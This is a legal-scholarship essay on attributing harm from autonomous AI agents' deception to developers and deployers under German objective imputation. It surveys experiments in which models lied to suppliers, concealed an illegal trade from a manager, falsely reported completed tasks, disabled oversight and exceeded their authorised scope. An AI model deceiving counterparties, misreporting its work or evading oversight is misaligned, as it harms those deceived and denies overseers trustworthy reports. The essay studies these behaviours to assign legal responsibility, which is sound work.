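# Attributing Deception by Autonomous AI Agents to Developers and Deployers: Objective Imputation and Its Alternatives

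## The question and the legal background

Objective imputation (in German, *objektive Zurechnung*) is a doctrine of continental criminal law about when a harmful result counts as a particular person's doing. It depends on whether the person created a risk the law forbids, whether that risk produced the harm, and whether someone else's free decision made the harm that other person's doing instead. Lawyers developed the doctrine by considering poisonings, shootings and road accidents. They did not have in mind a case where an AI agent, meaning a program that pursues a goal without constant human oversight, deceives someone although no human ordered, knew of or wanted the deception. Deception here means inducing a false belief in someone because doing so serves the agent's goal, and it does not imply that the agent is conscious. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents can already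 do this, for instance by strategically withholding information. The question is whether responsibility for the resulting harm falls on the company that built the agent, the company that put it to work, or nobody.

In a hypothetical case, a dealer in used industrial machines runs a sales agent built on another company's model and instructs it only to raise sales. When a buyer hesitates over a machine, the agent sends him an inspection certificate that it has made up. In the money variant, the buyer pays €40,000 for a machine worth €25,000, losing €15,000. In the injury variant, the certificate hides that a guard is missing, and the machine injures a worker.

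In earlier tests, the agent invented documents in 3% of simulated sales, and an available document check would have cut this to 0.5%. If real sales go like simulated ones, a thousand sales would produce about 30 false documents without the check and 5 with it. Nobody at either company told the agent to forge anything or saw the certificate before the buyer did.

The developer is the company that trains and supplies the model. The deployer is the dealer, who puts the agent to work and sets its task, tools and permissions. Some writers add a user, who works with the agent without having built it or set it up, such as a salesperson at the dealer's firm who monitors the chats. The buyer also messages the agent, but he is the person deceived and does not count as a user. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of crimes involving AI agents, suggests a new law with a separate duty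 for each role: the developer would have to make sure that the agent follows the law, the deployer would be liable without proof of fault if it did not, and the user would have to avoid illegal agents. Under existing law, prosecutors have to rely on general offences such as negligent injury. In *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) identify the difficulties of proving causation, attributing the outcome to someone's act or omission, and fixing the standard of care. They write about robots with bodies, but none of these difficulties depends on a body, so the list also applies fairly well to a sales agent.

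A human salesman who forged the certificate would clearly be the culprit, but when an AI agent forges it, there may be no culprit. Lawyers and philosophers call this a responsibility gap: a harm that would be someone's wrong if a human had caused it, but for which no human meets the conditions of responsibility. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project studies the conduct that creates this gap. It defines an AI crime as conduct by an agent that would be a crime if a human with the required mens rea had done the same. (Mens rea is the mental element of an offence, such as purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence.) *Operational Agency* (2026) attributes the gap to the distance between the human and the act. The AI's own decisions come between them, so the human neither closely controls the act nor knows of it, and lacks the required mental state. Just Security adds that the gap can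 remain even when all the facts are known. Missing evidence is the usual obstacle to blame, but here better logs of the agent's behaviour would not be enough to close the gap.

A deceptive agent does not always leave a responsibility gap. The Max Planck project itself treats human principals as candidates for punishment if they fail to build a legal compliance mechanism into their agents or delegate to them carelessly. A dealer who leaves out an available document check resembles one of these principals. Thomas Weigend, writing in the volume edited by Gless and Whalen-Bridge, also starts from a responsibility gap. He would hold corporations responsible for what their robots do, but only where humans acting for the corporation were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling them. An agent's autonomy therefore does not prove a gap by itself, and a gap can be established only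 after analysing what the humans did.

### The order of the analysis

A German-style analysis takes its questions in a fixed order. If any of the first five elements is missing, there is no completed offence, and even if all five are present, a justification or an excuse still rules out punishment. Applied to the invented case, the order runs like this:

1. Conduct. What did a human being do? The agent's message to the buyer does not qualify, so the analysis has to start further back, with the developer's release of the model or the dealer's decision to run the agent without the check.
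2. Result. The buyer is €15,000 poorer, or a worker is injured.
3. But-for causation. Would the result have failed to occur without that conduct?
4. Objective imputation. Does the result count, as a matter of legal evaluation, as this person's doing?
5. Intent or negligence. What did the person know and accept, or what should they have foreseen and avoided?
6. Unlawfulness. Does a justification apply, such as necessity or, on the prevailing view, consent? Nothing of the kind is in sight here.
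7. Culpability. Can the law blame this individual, or does an excuse such as mental illness stand in the way?

The first five steps make up the offence itself. Readers used to starting from the guilty mind may be surprised that the analysis asks what the dealer knew only after deciding whether the loss is the dealer's doing.

### Why causation reaches too far

Under the but-for test, conduct causes a result if the result, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. Wu (2026) sets out this test in *BGH, Beschl. v. 12.8.2025*, a commentary on a recent murder case that shows how broad the test is. A man stopped a car beside a motorway and stabbed his former wife inside it. She fled in panic onto the carriageway, where a lorry struck and killed her. The trial court convicted him of attempted murder, together with dangerous bodily harm and bodily harm resulting in death, but not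 of completed murder, because he had not foreseen the lorry. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2025), changed the verdict to murder. It held that every condition that brought about the result is a cause, regardless of whether the victim, a third party or the perpetrator added a further one. Causation fails only if a later event cancels the effect of the earlier condition and brings about the result alone, through a new chain of causes.

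By that standard the dealer and the developer both caused the buyer's loss, because the agent would not exist without the developer's model and the certificate would not exist without the dealer's deployment. The agent's forgery and the buyer's decision to pay do not break the causal chain, since both build on what the two companies set up. But by the same reasoning, the loss was also caused by the firm that rented out the servers, the factory that sold the dealer the old machine, and the friend who recommended the dealer to the buyer. Hefendehl makes the same point about the seller of a murder weapon in the Freiburg lecture notes *Der objektive Unrechtstatbestand*: the sale is a cause of the killing, and the law needs a further reason to hold the seller responsible or to let him go.

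Causing a harm while carelessly breaking a rule is not enough to make someone responsible for that harm. *Negligence and responsibility in German Road Traffic Law* describes a driver, A, who knows that his left indicator is broken and drives to work anyway. When he stops at a crossing to give way, the driver behind him, who is too close and not paying attention, runs into him, and the passenger in the second car is hurt. A caused the injury, because the collision would not have happened without his car at the crossing. He was also careless, because the rules forbade him to drive with a broken indicator. Yet nobody would blame him for the passenger's injury, because the broken indicator had nothing to do with it. Similarly, a company may have broken some rule about AI systems when its agent deceives a buyer, but that breach may have nothing to do with the deception.

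The but-for test has a second weakness, opposite to the first, because it can also exclude real causes. Puppe (1980), in *The Result and its Causal Explanation in Criminal Law*, recalls an old classroom case in which the father of a murder victim attends the murderer's execution, pushes the executioner aside and carries out the execution himself. The murderer would have died anyway, so on a strict reading of the test the father did not cause the death, though intuitively he did. The same problem arises with a sales agent if a salesman at the dealer's firm was ready to send an identical forgery had the agent not done so. The words "in its concrete form" are meant to handle such cases, since a sale won by the agent's certificate is a different event from one won by the salesman's, but they work less well the more closely the substitute resembles the original.

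### The formula and its tests

Objective imputation is the answer that most German scholars give to the first of these weaknesses. Leu (2022), in *Kritik der objektiven Zurechnung*, a Bernese dissertation that is critical of the doctrine, finds one basic formula in nearly all the textbooks. A result that human conduct has caused is imputable only if the conduct created a legally disapproved danger of that result, and the danger then materialised in the actual course of events. With the question of other people's responsibility set apart, this gives three tests:

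- Impermissible risk: the person's conduct must have created or increased a risk to a protected interest beyond what the law allows for the activity in question.
- Realisation of the risk: the harm must result from the very risk that made the conduct forbidden, and not from some other risk.
- Intervening free act: no responsible decision by another person, or by the victim, may have made the harm that person's doing instead.

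Textbooks disagree about where the last test belongs. Leu finds that some writers treat it as part of risk creation, some as part of risk realisation, and some as a separate principle. Hefendehl, discussing victims who endanger themselves, thinks the classification does not matter. That seems right for the invented case, because under any classification the question is whether the buyer's own decision to pay relieves the dealer of responsibility.

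The formula applies in addition to the mental element, and two of Hefendehl's examples show that the two work independently. In one, a woman persuades her rich aunt to take a plane trip, hoping for a crash, and the plane crashes. She caused the death and wanted it, but it is not imputed to her, because the law permits the ordinary risk of flying and her wishes do not increase that risk. In the other, someone puts too little poison into a glass to kill, and a second person's dose makes up the difference. Hefendehl thinks the death can be imputed to the first poisoner, who created the danger that somebody would build on the situation. But if that poisoner believed the first dose was sufficient and did not consider that anyone else might add to it, the intent does not cover the way the death came about, and the poisoner is liable only for an attempt.

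Even if the €15,000 loss is fully imputable to the dealer, a dealer who did not know about the forged certificate has not committed fraud, because fraud requires intent. In the injury variant, negligence is enough for an offence of causing bodily harm, so whether the harm is imputable to the dealer and whether the dealer was negligent become nearly the same question. According to Leu, Claus Roxin, the doctrine's best-known advocate, holds that in negligent result offences objective imputation conclusively decides whether the offence elements are met, with no separate element of a breached duty of care. On that view, the test of impermissible risk already contains most of what a lawyer elsewhere would call negligence.

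Most authors describe imputation as a filter that excludes irrelevant causes, because causation alone is too broad a test. A minority objects that causation has no legal significance on its own, so it cannot establish a liability that imputation then limits. In their view, the result becomes the person's doing only through imputation. For intentional offences, Ingke Goeckenjan takes a third position, which Leu also sets out. She holds that responsibility rests on the person having anticipated the course of events, and that normative limits on it should stay exceptional. Her view matters most for unintended deception, because a developer or deployer who did not anticipate the forgery would not be responsible for an intentional offence in the first place, leaving imputation nothing to limit. On all three views, imputation is necessary for liability but not sufficient.

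### Where the doctrine comes from

The name "objective imputation" goes back to Karl Larenz, who in 1927 looked in Hegel's legal philosophy for a way to distinguish a person's own deed from an accident. As Larenz read him, Hegel imputed to people only what they had willed, which left no room for negligence. Larenz argued that not knowing can itself be a work of freedom if the person could have known, so imputation should extend to whatever was foreseeable. He judged this by what an insightful person in the actor's position could have foreseen, not by the individual's own abilities. This was an early step towards holding people responsible for results they had not foreseen.

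Richard Honig brought objective imputation into criminal law in 1930. He separated two judgements that earlier theories had combined: whether conduct caused a result, which is a matter of fact, and whether that should matter legally, which is a matter of evaluation. His criterion was whether one could conceive of the result as a purpose of the conduct, regardless of what the person actually wanted. Development then stopped because Honig was Jewish and the Nazi regime forbade citing Jewish authors. The few scholars who used his ideas mostly did so without naming him.

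Roxin developed the idea further in 1970, in an essay for a volume in Honig's honour. In one example, an uncle sends his nephew out into a thunderstorm and lightning strikes the boy. For Roxin, the result is not imputed to the uncle because sending someone outdoors creates no measurable risk of death, and it doesn't matter whether he could have controlled the lightning. This reasoning made risk the centre of the doctrine. Roxin's pupil Hans-Joachim Rudolphi set out the two-step formula in use today in a 1975 commentary. He distinguished between creating a danger and realising it, as Karl Engisch had already done before the war. By the mid-1980s nearly every major German textbook and commentary covered the doctrine, and Goeckenjan (2017), in *Revision der Lehre von der objektiven Zurechnung*, called it the prevailing opinion in the German literature.

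Spain and Latin America were well prepared for the theory of objective imputation because German criminal-law theory had been reaching them since 1917, when Luis Jiménez de Asúa and Quintiliano Saldaña translated Franz von Liszt's textbook. *La recepción de la dogmática penal alemana en España y Latinoamérica* (Bacigalupo Zapater, 2019) recounts this history. Many Latin American monographs on objective imputation have appeared since the early 1990s, and Rodas Vera's *La teoría de la imputación objetiva de la doctrina dominante* follows the theory's reception into Peruvian case law. The theory is still debated in Spain, where Gimbernat Ordeig (2020) defended it against its critics and against some of its own supporters in *En defensa de la teoría de la imputación objetiva contra sus detractores*.

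The doctrine's critics have reasonable objections. Bernd Schünemann has compared it to a giant octopus whose tentacles keep reaching into new and unrelated fields, and Eric Hilgendorf has called it a lumber room for unsolved problems. Leu's own survey partly supports them, since the content of many of the individual tests remains unsettled after almost fifty years. Armin Kaufmann made a sharper objection in 1985. He argued that the doctrine is superfluous for intentional offences, because the offence is complete if the person intended to bring about the result in the way it happened, and liability for an intentional offence fails anyway if they did not. Others object that the test is less objective than its name suggests, because it takes into account any special knowledge the defendant had. Many of the doctrine's defenders admit this and see no great harm in it. In the invented case, the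 3% figure would therefore count against anyone who had read the test report, even at the stage of deciding whether they created a forbidden risk.

German courts have been more reserved about objective imputation than German legal scholars. Wu notes that in intentional offences committed by a positive act, the BGH consistently does not use the doctrine but deals with the same questions under intent, by comparing the course of events the defendant imagined with the one that occurred. In the motorway case, the court found causation and then asked whether the woman had freely and responsibly endangered herself. It decided that she had not, because flight was her only way out, and treated the lorry as an insignificant departure from what the defendant had planned. The court did not mention objective imputation, although Wu counts the courts' recognition of free self-endangerment as a partial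 acceptance of it. The doctrine matters to the courts mainly in negligence cases. The pattern is similar in Switzerland, where three of the four published leading decisions in which Leu found the Federal Supreme Court using the term "objective imputation" concerned negligent offences.

The BGH's approach, which relies on intent, does not work for unintended deception. Nobody at the dealer's firm imagined a forged certificate, so there is no imagined course of events to compare with the real one. Unless a prosecutor can show that someone there foresaw false documents and accepted them, a German court would have to ask whether the harm is the dealer's doing only in a negligence trial, which would cover the worker's injury but not the buyer's €15,000.

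## Experiments on AI agents that deceive without being told to

The dealer's sales agent is hypothetical, but researchers have seen real models deceive managers, suppliers and customers in simulations. The experiments differ in what researchers tell the model. Some tell it to deceive. Others give it a goal that deception would help it reach and let it choose how to pursue it. In a few studies, no one tells the model to deceive and it has no obvious reason to. Experiments that tell the model to deceive show only that it can do so on request, so they reveal little about deception that no human wanted.

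*Evolving Deception* (2026) studies agents that bid for a client's project. None of them fits the client's needs perfectly, so each can gain by misdescribing itself. In one condition, the researchers added a paragraph telling the agents that they were "authorized and encouraged to use deceptive tactics". In another, the added paragraph told them not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. A dealer who gave his sales agent the first paragraph would have ordered the deception, and a prosecutor could treat the agent as his tool. The dealer in the invented case only told the agent to raise sales, so the experiments closest to his situation are those in which the pressure to deceive comes from the goal.

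### The simulated trader

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published the best-known early experiment in 2023. Caballero Wilson and López Herbert describe it in a Spanish law article, *¿A quién debe atribuirse la responsabilidad penal por operaciones de insider trading*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, managed investments for a simulated company, with explicit instructions to avoid illegal conduct. It received a confidential tip about a coming merger. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged that the rules forbade trading on the tip, but concluded that the company's survival depended on the trade. Every version of GPT-4 that Apollo tested made the illegal trade in more than 75% of runs. The model then told its manager that it had acted on signs in the market, and the rates of concealment were similarly high. Apollo could recognise the deception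 because it had planted the tip and could compare it with the explanation the manager received.

In this experiment the model deceived someone on the deployer's own side, whereas the sales agent deceives an outsider. The result still matters to the dealer, because it means he cannot supervise an agent just by asking it what it did. Caballero Wilson and López Herbert argue that managers cannot prevent conduct that gets around their controls if they do not know this can happen, and that punishing them anyway would violate the principle of culpability in Spanish law. That is a good argument for the first manager this happens to, but it has become weaker since 2023, because anyone who reads about Apollo's experiment knows that an agent can get around an explicit prohibition and then hide it.

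Later experiments found similar behaviour in other models. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) summarises one by Meinke and colleagues, who tested leading models in six scenarios. At least five models, from four companies, deceived strategically, and their behaviour included disabling oversight mechanisms and slipping subtle errors into their work. Schoen and colleagues tried deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches models to reason about explicit rules before they act. It reduced such behaviour but did not eliminate it.

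Starace and colleagues stress that nobody had designed or trained these models to deceive and that no reward signal encouraged misrepresentation. The second claim goes further than the evidence. Meinke and colleagues tested finished models, which cannot rule out that training sometimes rewarded a false report that a grader failed to catch. If that happened, the deception would still be unintended, but something the developer did would have helped cause it.

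### Agents that run simulated businesses

Some experiments in simulated commerce are closer to the sales agent. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run real and simulated businesses to see how they behave, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email and deals with customers who demand refunds. Some of the simulated suppliers are dishonest. The instructions make profit the model's primary goal and state that its work will be judged "solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year.

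Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers in tests in September 2026. Each model ran the benchmark's vending business six times alone, and the three then competed in four more games. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it can draw on at that moment) or the model's written reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

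In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for and failed to get. The competitor matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and presented the results as what that distributor had charged. It also claimed to have bought from the distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. xAI's Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another wholesaler was charging $2.45 when the real price was $2.55.

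A model could succeed without lying. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and it made more money than any of the three, with an average final balance of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did lie and came close with $14,428. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. If those results carried over to the dealer's business, he could avoid some deception by paying for the more expensive model. Choosing that model would then be a precaution that costs money, much like the document check.

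Honesty also varied from one version of a model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes how three earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, deceived others, for example by lying about having paid refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors but did not show the other misconduct. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, a later model, tried to get a lower price by inventing a competitor's offer, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 did the same. A dealer who tests his agent and then lets the developer replace the underlying model can't assume that his test results still apply.

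Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model's task in the February 2026 test was to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. Inc., a business magazine, says the model invented quotes from other suppliers. The test seems better treated as one of strong pressure from a goal than as one close to ordered deception. Although "whatever it takes" could be read as permission to lie, a sales manager who uses the phrase with human staff has not normally asked them to forge documents. An agent with a milder instruction, such as the dealer's, would probably deceive less.

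Businesses can also put agents under pressure that nobody wrote into the instructions. In the simulations in *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), companies run by agents often went bankrupt, and the need to recover losses could lead the agents to switch tools, sometimes to harmful ones. The study is not about deception, but it suggests that a sales agent that behaves well in a good quarter might behave badly in a poor one. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews earlier work on agents in markets and finds that their conduct tends to worsen once honesty conflicts with their payoff.

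Two other studies more closely resemble the sale of a defective machine. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), simulated sellers know the true quality of their goods, but buyers learn it only after paying. Before that, buyers see only the advertised quality, the price, the seller's reputation and whether there is a warranty. The researchers can change one market rule while keeping everything else the same, which lets them test whether the rule itself reduces deception. The dealer would need a similar comparison to support the claim that a document check cuts forgeries from 3% to 0.5%. Nair's *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?* (2026) describes the other study, from New York University, and reports that its agents misrepresented product defects and made up company policies without being told to. This is the closest match to the concealment of the missing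 guard, but Nair's account is weak evidence because it is second-hand and gives no rates.

### Agents without an obvious reason to deceive

Results are harder to interpret when the agent has no strong goal that deception would serve. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual computers. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks working with the agents and trying to break them. In several cases an agent reported completing a task when it had not, such as deleting confidential information that remained accessible.

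These reports were false and would have misled an owner who believed them, but they may have been mistakes. Deception requires that the false belief serve the agent's goal, and it is not clear what goal an agent would serve by wrongly reporting a deletion. Shapira and colleagues avoid the issue by using words such as "believed" only as shorthand for what the agents observably did. Whether an agent deceived or made a mistake does not change the victim's loss. The buyer would still have lost €15,000 if the sales agent had attached the wrong machine's certificate by mistake. But it does affect what a company should have guarded against, because better memory and record-keeping may prevent mistakes but will not stop an agent that gains by deceiving.

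The study describes eleven cases and does not estimate how often such failures happen. Its method suits a search for unknown weaknesses, where one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The study therefore supports the claim that agents can give false reports without being told to deceive.

### What developers find before release

Developers run their own tests for deception and publish some of the results when they release a model. According to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed, Anthropic's July 2026 release material reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published results in which the same model had invented competitors' quotes.

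The two findings can both be correct. TechFeed explains that Anthropic used a standard audit environment, while Andon Labs had the model compete against rivals for money. A model can be honest in most situations and still lie when it haggles. A developer's low overall rate therefore helps a deployer choose between models, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model in the job it will do. The dealer was right to test the model in simulated sales, but he ignored the results.

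In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of results from its own tests. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its actions properly.

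A comparison with a predecessor shows that the new model was worse, but not how often it deceived anyone. The episode still matters for attributing responsibility to developers because it shows that a developer can detect a tendency to deceive before any customer uses the model, and can realistically withhold the model even a few weeks before launch. A developer that saw similar results and released the model anyway could not plausibly claim to be surprised when its agents deceived people.

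### When a false statement counts as deception

All these experiments need a way to tell deception from error. People usually do this by asking what the speaker knew and intended. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) summarise the everyday concept of deception in three elements: someone represents something false as true, knows that it is false, and intends another person to believe it. The third element is the hardest to apply to a machine. Ashton and Franklin also discuss a legal definition by the philosopher Antony Duff, on which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition does not require elaborate planning, but it still refers to wants and beliefs, which no one can observe directly in an AI agent.

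In 2023 the computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of intent that depends on behaviour instead. Suppose the outcome of an action had been guaranteed to happen anyway. If some other action would then have served the agent at least as well, the agent took the original action in order to bring about that outcome. In symbols, let U(a) be the payoff the agent expects from the action a that it took, and let U(b | O) be the payoff it expects from a different action b if outcome O is guaranteed. The agent intended O if there is an alternative b for which

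U(b | O) ≥ U(a).

Ward and colleagues also require that O contain nothing superfluous, because otherwise side effects would count as intended. On their account, an agent deceives if it intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief that the agent does not share.

In the soda negotiation, Opus 5.5 told the new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the outcome in question is the supplier's belief that this was true. If the supplier had been going to believe it anyway, perhaps because of a rumour in the trade, an email that simply asked for a good price would have got the same discount, and the model would not have needed the false figure. On this reading, the model wrote the figure to create the false belief. The other two conditions also hold, because the statement was false and the model had recently paid $1.35.

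This reading assumes that the model was trying to get the discount and had not just copied the wrong line from its notes. Researchers could test this by repeating the negotiation many times and having the supplier open half of the runs by saying that it already knew the model was paying $1.00. If the false figure mostly disappeared from those runs, that would be strong evidence of deception. If it appeared equally often in both halves, copying would be the better explanation. The test needs many runs because a model does not give the same answer every time.

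The definition makes precise the idea that an agent deceives someone because doing so serves its goal, without any claim about consciousness. It applies only to the agent, so even if the sales agent intended, in this sense, that the buyer believe the forged certificate, that does not mean the dealer intended anything.

### From the laboratory to real sales

Many experiments are small, so the rates they measure may be wrong even for the simulation itself. A model that lied in 39% of simulated years would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing six years without a lie, so six such years are weak evidence that a model is honest. The dealer would need about 600 independent simulated sales without a forgery to be 95% confident that his agent forges documents in fewer than 0.5% of sales.

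Even a precise laboratory rate may not match the rate in real sales. Simulated suppliers may accept invented quotes more readily or less readily than real ones would, and a simulated business cannot be taken to court. The model may also recognise the test, as Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 did when it worked out that it was in a simulation. A model that detects a test might behave better, which would make the laboratory rate too low. Or it might treat the situation as a game in which bluffing is acceptable, as in poker, which would make the rate too high. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson considers it unproven that models can reliably tell a benchmark from real operations. If they can't, a habit of bluffing in games could carry over into real sales.

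Some scenarios are also contrived. In Apollo's experiment, an illegal tip arrived just when it could save a company in danger, a situation few real trading agents will face. Haggling over the price of soda is much more ordinary, so the Vending-Bench results are probably better evidence about commercial agents, although their rates of deception do not carry over to real businesses either. For a lawyer, the experiments are better evidence that a type of deception can occur than of how often it will. A company that wants to know the rate will have to measure it in its own business.

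The models' written reasoning is a further source of uncertainty, because the text that a model writes before acting may not describe what produced the action. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by arranging the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. This made models more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Caballero Wilson and López Herbert, however, treat GPT-4's reasoning as a record of a deliberate decision to break the rules, and Nair goes further and says that the traces in the New York study revealed "internal intent".

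Opus 5.5's invented price list shows why records are better evidence than a model's reasoning. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was calculating "counter prices", which sounds like an ordinary counter-offer, but its email presented the same numbers as the previous distributor's prices. Someone who read only the reasoning might have missed the lie, but comparing the email with the purchase records would have revealed it. The part of Andon Labs' rule based on whether the true figure was in the context window is therefore more reliable than the part based on the model's reasoning. A dealer could likewise compare the certificates his agent sends with those in his files.

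### What companies could have known, and when

Whether a harm was legally foreseeable depends partly on what people knew when the company released or deployed its agent. Developers could be expected to follow the research from the beginning. A dealer in used machines that deployed an agent could not be expected to do so, but by early 2026 it could have learned from the general and business press that agents had lied in commercial tests.

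- November 2023: Apollo's experiment showed that an agent could break an explicit rule under pressure and then deceive its own manager about it.
- October 2024: Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, included deception in a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI. They argued that knowledge of the listed risks belongs to the state of the art in safety engineering, though they described some of the countermeasures as experimental.
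- August 2025: Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covered agents running seven real vending machines. Monitoring for deception had become part of operating agents, at least for one specialist company.
- February 2026: News coverage of Opus 4.6 described an agent that lied in pursuit of profit. From this point, a deployer without technical knowledge could have learned of the problem.
- March 2026: The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, published a paper on agentic AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted that it discussed troubling behaviour, seen in simulations, by models already in commercial use.
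- July 2026: The contrasting results for Opus 5 gave deployers a reason not to rely on a developer's general honesty tests alone.
- September 2026: Three current models from three developers lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' test, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception.

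## Creating a risk that the law does not permit

The first test of objective imputation is whether the developer or the deployer created a risk that the law does not permit, which depends partly on what companies could have known about deceptive agents. A court can apply this test in four steps. It identifies the interest at stake, then asks whether the conduct raised the risk to that interest, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether the law permitted the risk anyway. Legal scholars have worked out these steps mostly for self-driving cars, drones and other machines, so applying them to an agent that lies means reasoning by analogy.

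### The interest at stake and the added risk

German law punishes fraud because it damages property, and negligent injury because it damages the body, so a false belief is not itself the harm that these offences cover. The interest at stake is the buyer's property in the money variant and the worker's bodily integrity in the injury variant.

A court should therefore read the 3% figure as the chance of a false document, not the chance of harm. For harm to follow, the buyer must also rely on the document, and the machine must be worse than the document states, so a forged certificate for a sound machine endangers hardly anyone. Suppose that one forgery in ten costs a buyer €15,000. A thousand sales would then cause about €45,000 of losses without the check and about €7,500 with it.

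Whether the dealer raised the risk depends on what his conduct is compared with. He might argue that human salesmen lie too, and that his agent deceives buyers less often than the staff it replaced. If those staff had forged documents in 4% of sales, switching to the agent would have made buyers safer. That is a good defense against the charge that he should never have used an agent, but not against the charge that he ran it without the check, because the right comparison there is the same agent with the check.

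### What a careful person would have foreseen

To decide whether a harm was objectively foreseeable, a court asks what a conscientious person from the defendant's social or professional circle would have expected before it happened. Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, explains that on the prevailing German view this person also has the defendant's special knowledge and skills. A lorry driver who knows that the cyclist ahead is drunk must therefore leave more than the usual distance when overtaking. Kızılırmak applies the same reasoning to a programmer who happens to discover that the company's language model reveals state secrets to ordinary users. The programmer may not simply carry on working. The dealer's knowledge of the 3% figure counts in the same way, even if most dealers in used machines have never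 heard of such a thing.

Lack of skill does not help the defendant much. German lawyers call it negligent undertaking when someone takes on a dangerous activity without the ability to keep it safe, because the carelessness lies in taking it on. A dealer who does not know how to test or supervise an AI sales agent should get help or not use one.

A rule that expects more of people who know more gives them a reason not to find out. Kızılırmak shares the worry that companies might cut back their risk analyses, and suggests that the legislature should oblige them to investigate. Existing negligence law may already do so, according to Münster's dissertation on autonomous machines, *Bestrafte Innovation?* (2022), which argues that a manufacturer's duty of care can include producing new knowledge about risks through extensive training and test runs. If that is right, a developer that never tested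 for deception is no better off than one that tested and ignored the results. A dealer's duty would be lighter, but a trial run before the agent talks to customers seems a modest requirement.

### The dispute over unpredictable behaviour

Nobody can predict exactly what a learning system will do in a particular case. Gleß and Weigend (2014), in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht*, describe two opposite conclusions one could draw from this. Either the people behind an autonomous agent are never negligent, because they could not foresee what it did, or they must expect anything, so every kind of harm counts as foreseeable. Gleß and Weigend reject the first conclusion by analogy with a zoo director who lets a tiger out. If the tiger bites a passer-by, the director cannot escape blame by arguing that wild animals are unpredictable.

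The tiger example shows that unpredictability is no excuse, but it doesn't show that releasing an unpredictable system is always wrong. Unlike a tiger on the loose, many unpredictable systems are useful. Gleß and Weigend accept this. They point out that once all conceivable harm counts as foreseeable, foreseeability no longer limits anyone's liability, so the limits have to come from the duty of care.

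Others are less willing to give up foreseeability as a limit. Beck, in *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme*, observes that autonomy makes it easier to foresee that a system will eventually hurt someone but harder to foresee how. If the abstract possibility of harm were enough for liability, anyone who built or used such systems would face a high risk of prosecution, since some injuries are certain to happen. Beck would therefore have courts consider how likely, large and specific the harm was. Sachoulidou, in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, goes further and rejects negligence liability where the system's own learning made the harmful event unpredictable, unless the person had a legal duty to supervise the system and failed to step in. Yuan, in *Lernende Roboter und Fahrlässigkeitsdelikt*, warns against letting people off too quickly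 because a system looks like a black box, since programmers make many decisions when they build a learning system and can be careless in any of them.

Tatjana Hörnle, in the volume edited by Gless and Whalen-Bridge, considers whether it could be negligent merely to expose people to a somewhat unpredictable robot. She thinks treating this as negligent might be reasonable when such robots first come onto the market. In the long term, she prefers strict licensing and civil compensation, and would give up punishing people just for developing and selling robots that learn.

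Much of this dispute does not apply to the sales agent, because it concerns harms that nobody could have described beforehand. The dealer's tests had already shown the kind of behaviour, the setting and the approximate rate. He could not know which buyer would get a forged certificate, but the same is true of ordinary product defects. If 3% of the brakes in a production batch fail, the manufacturer cannot tell which car will crash, but no court would call the crash unforeseeable for that reason. If the agent had instead phoned the buyer's bank and posed as the buyer to raise his credit limit, the dealer could argue far more plausibly that the tests had given no sign of such behaviour.

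### Where permitted risk ends

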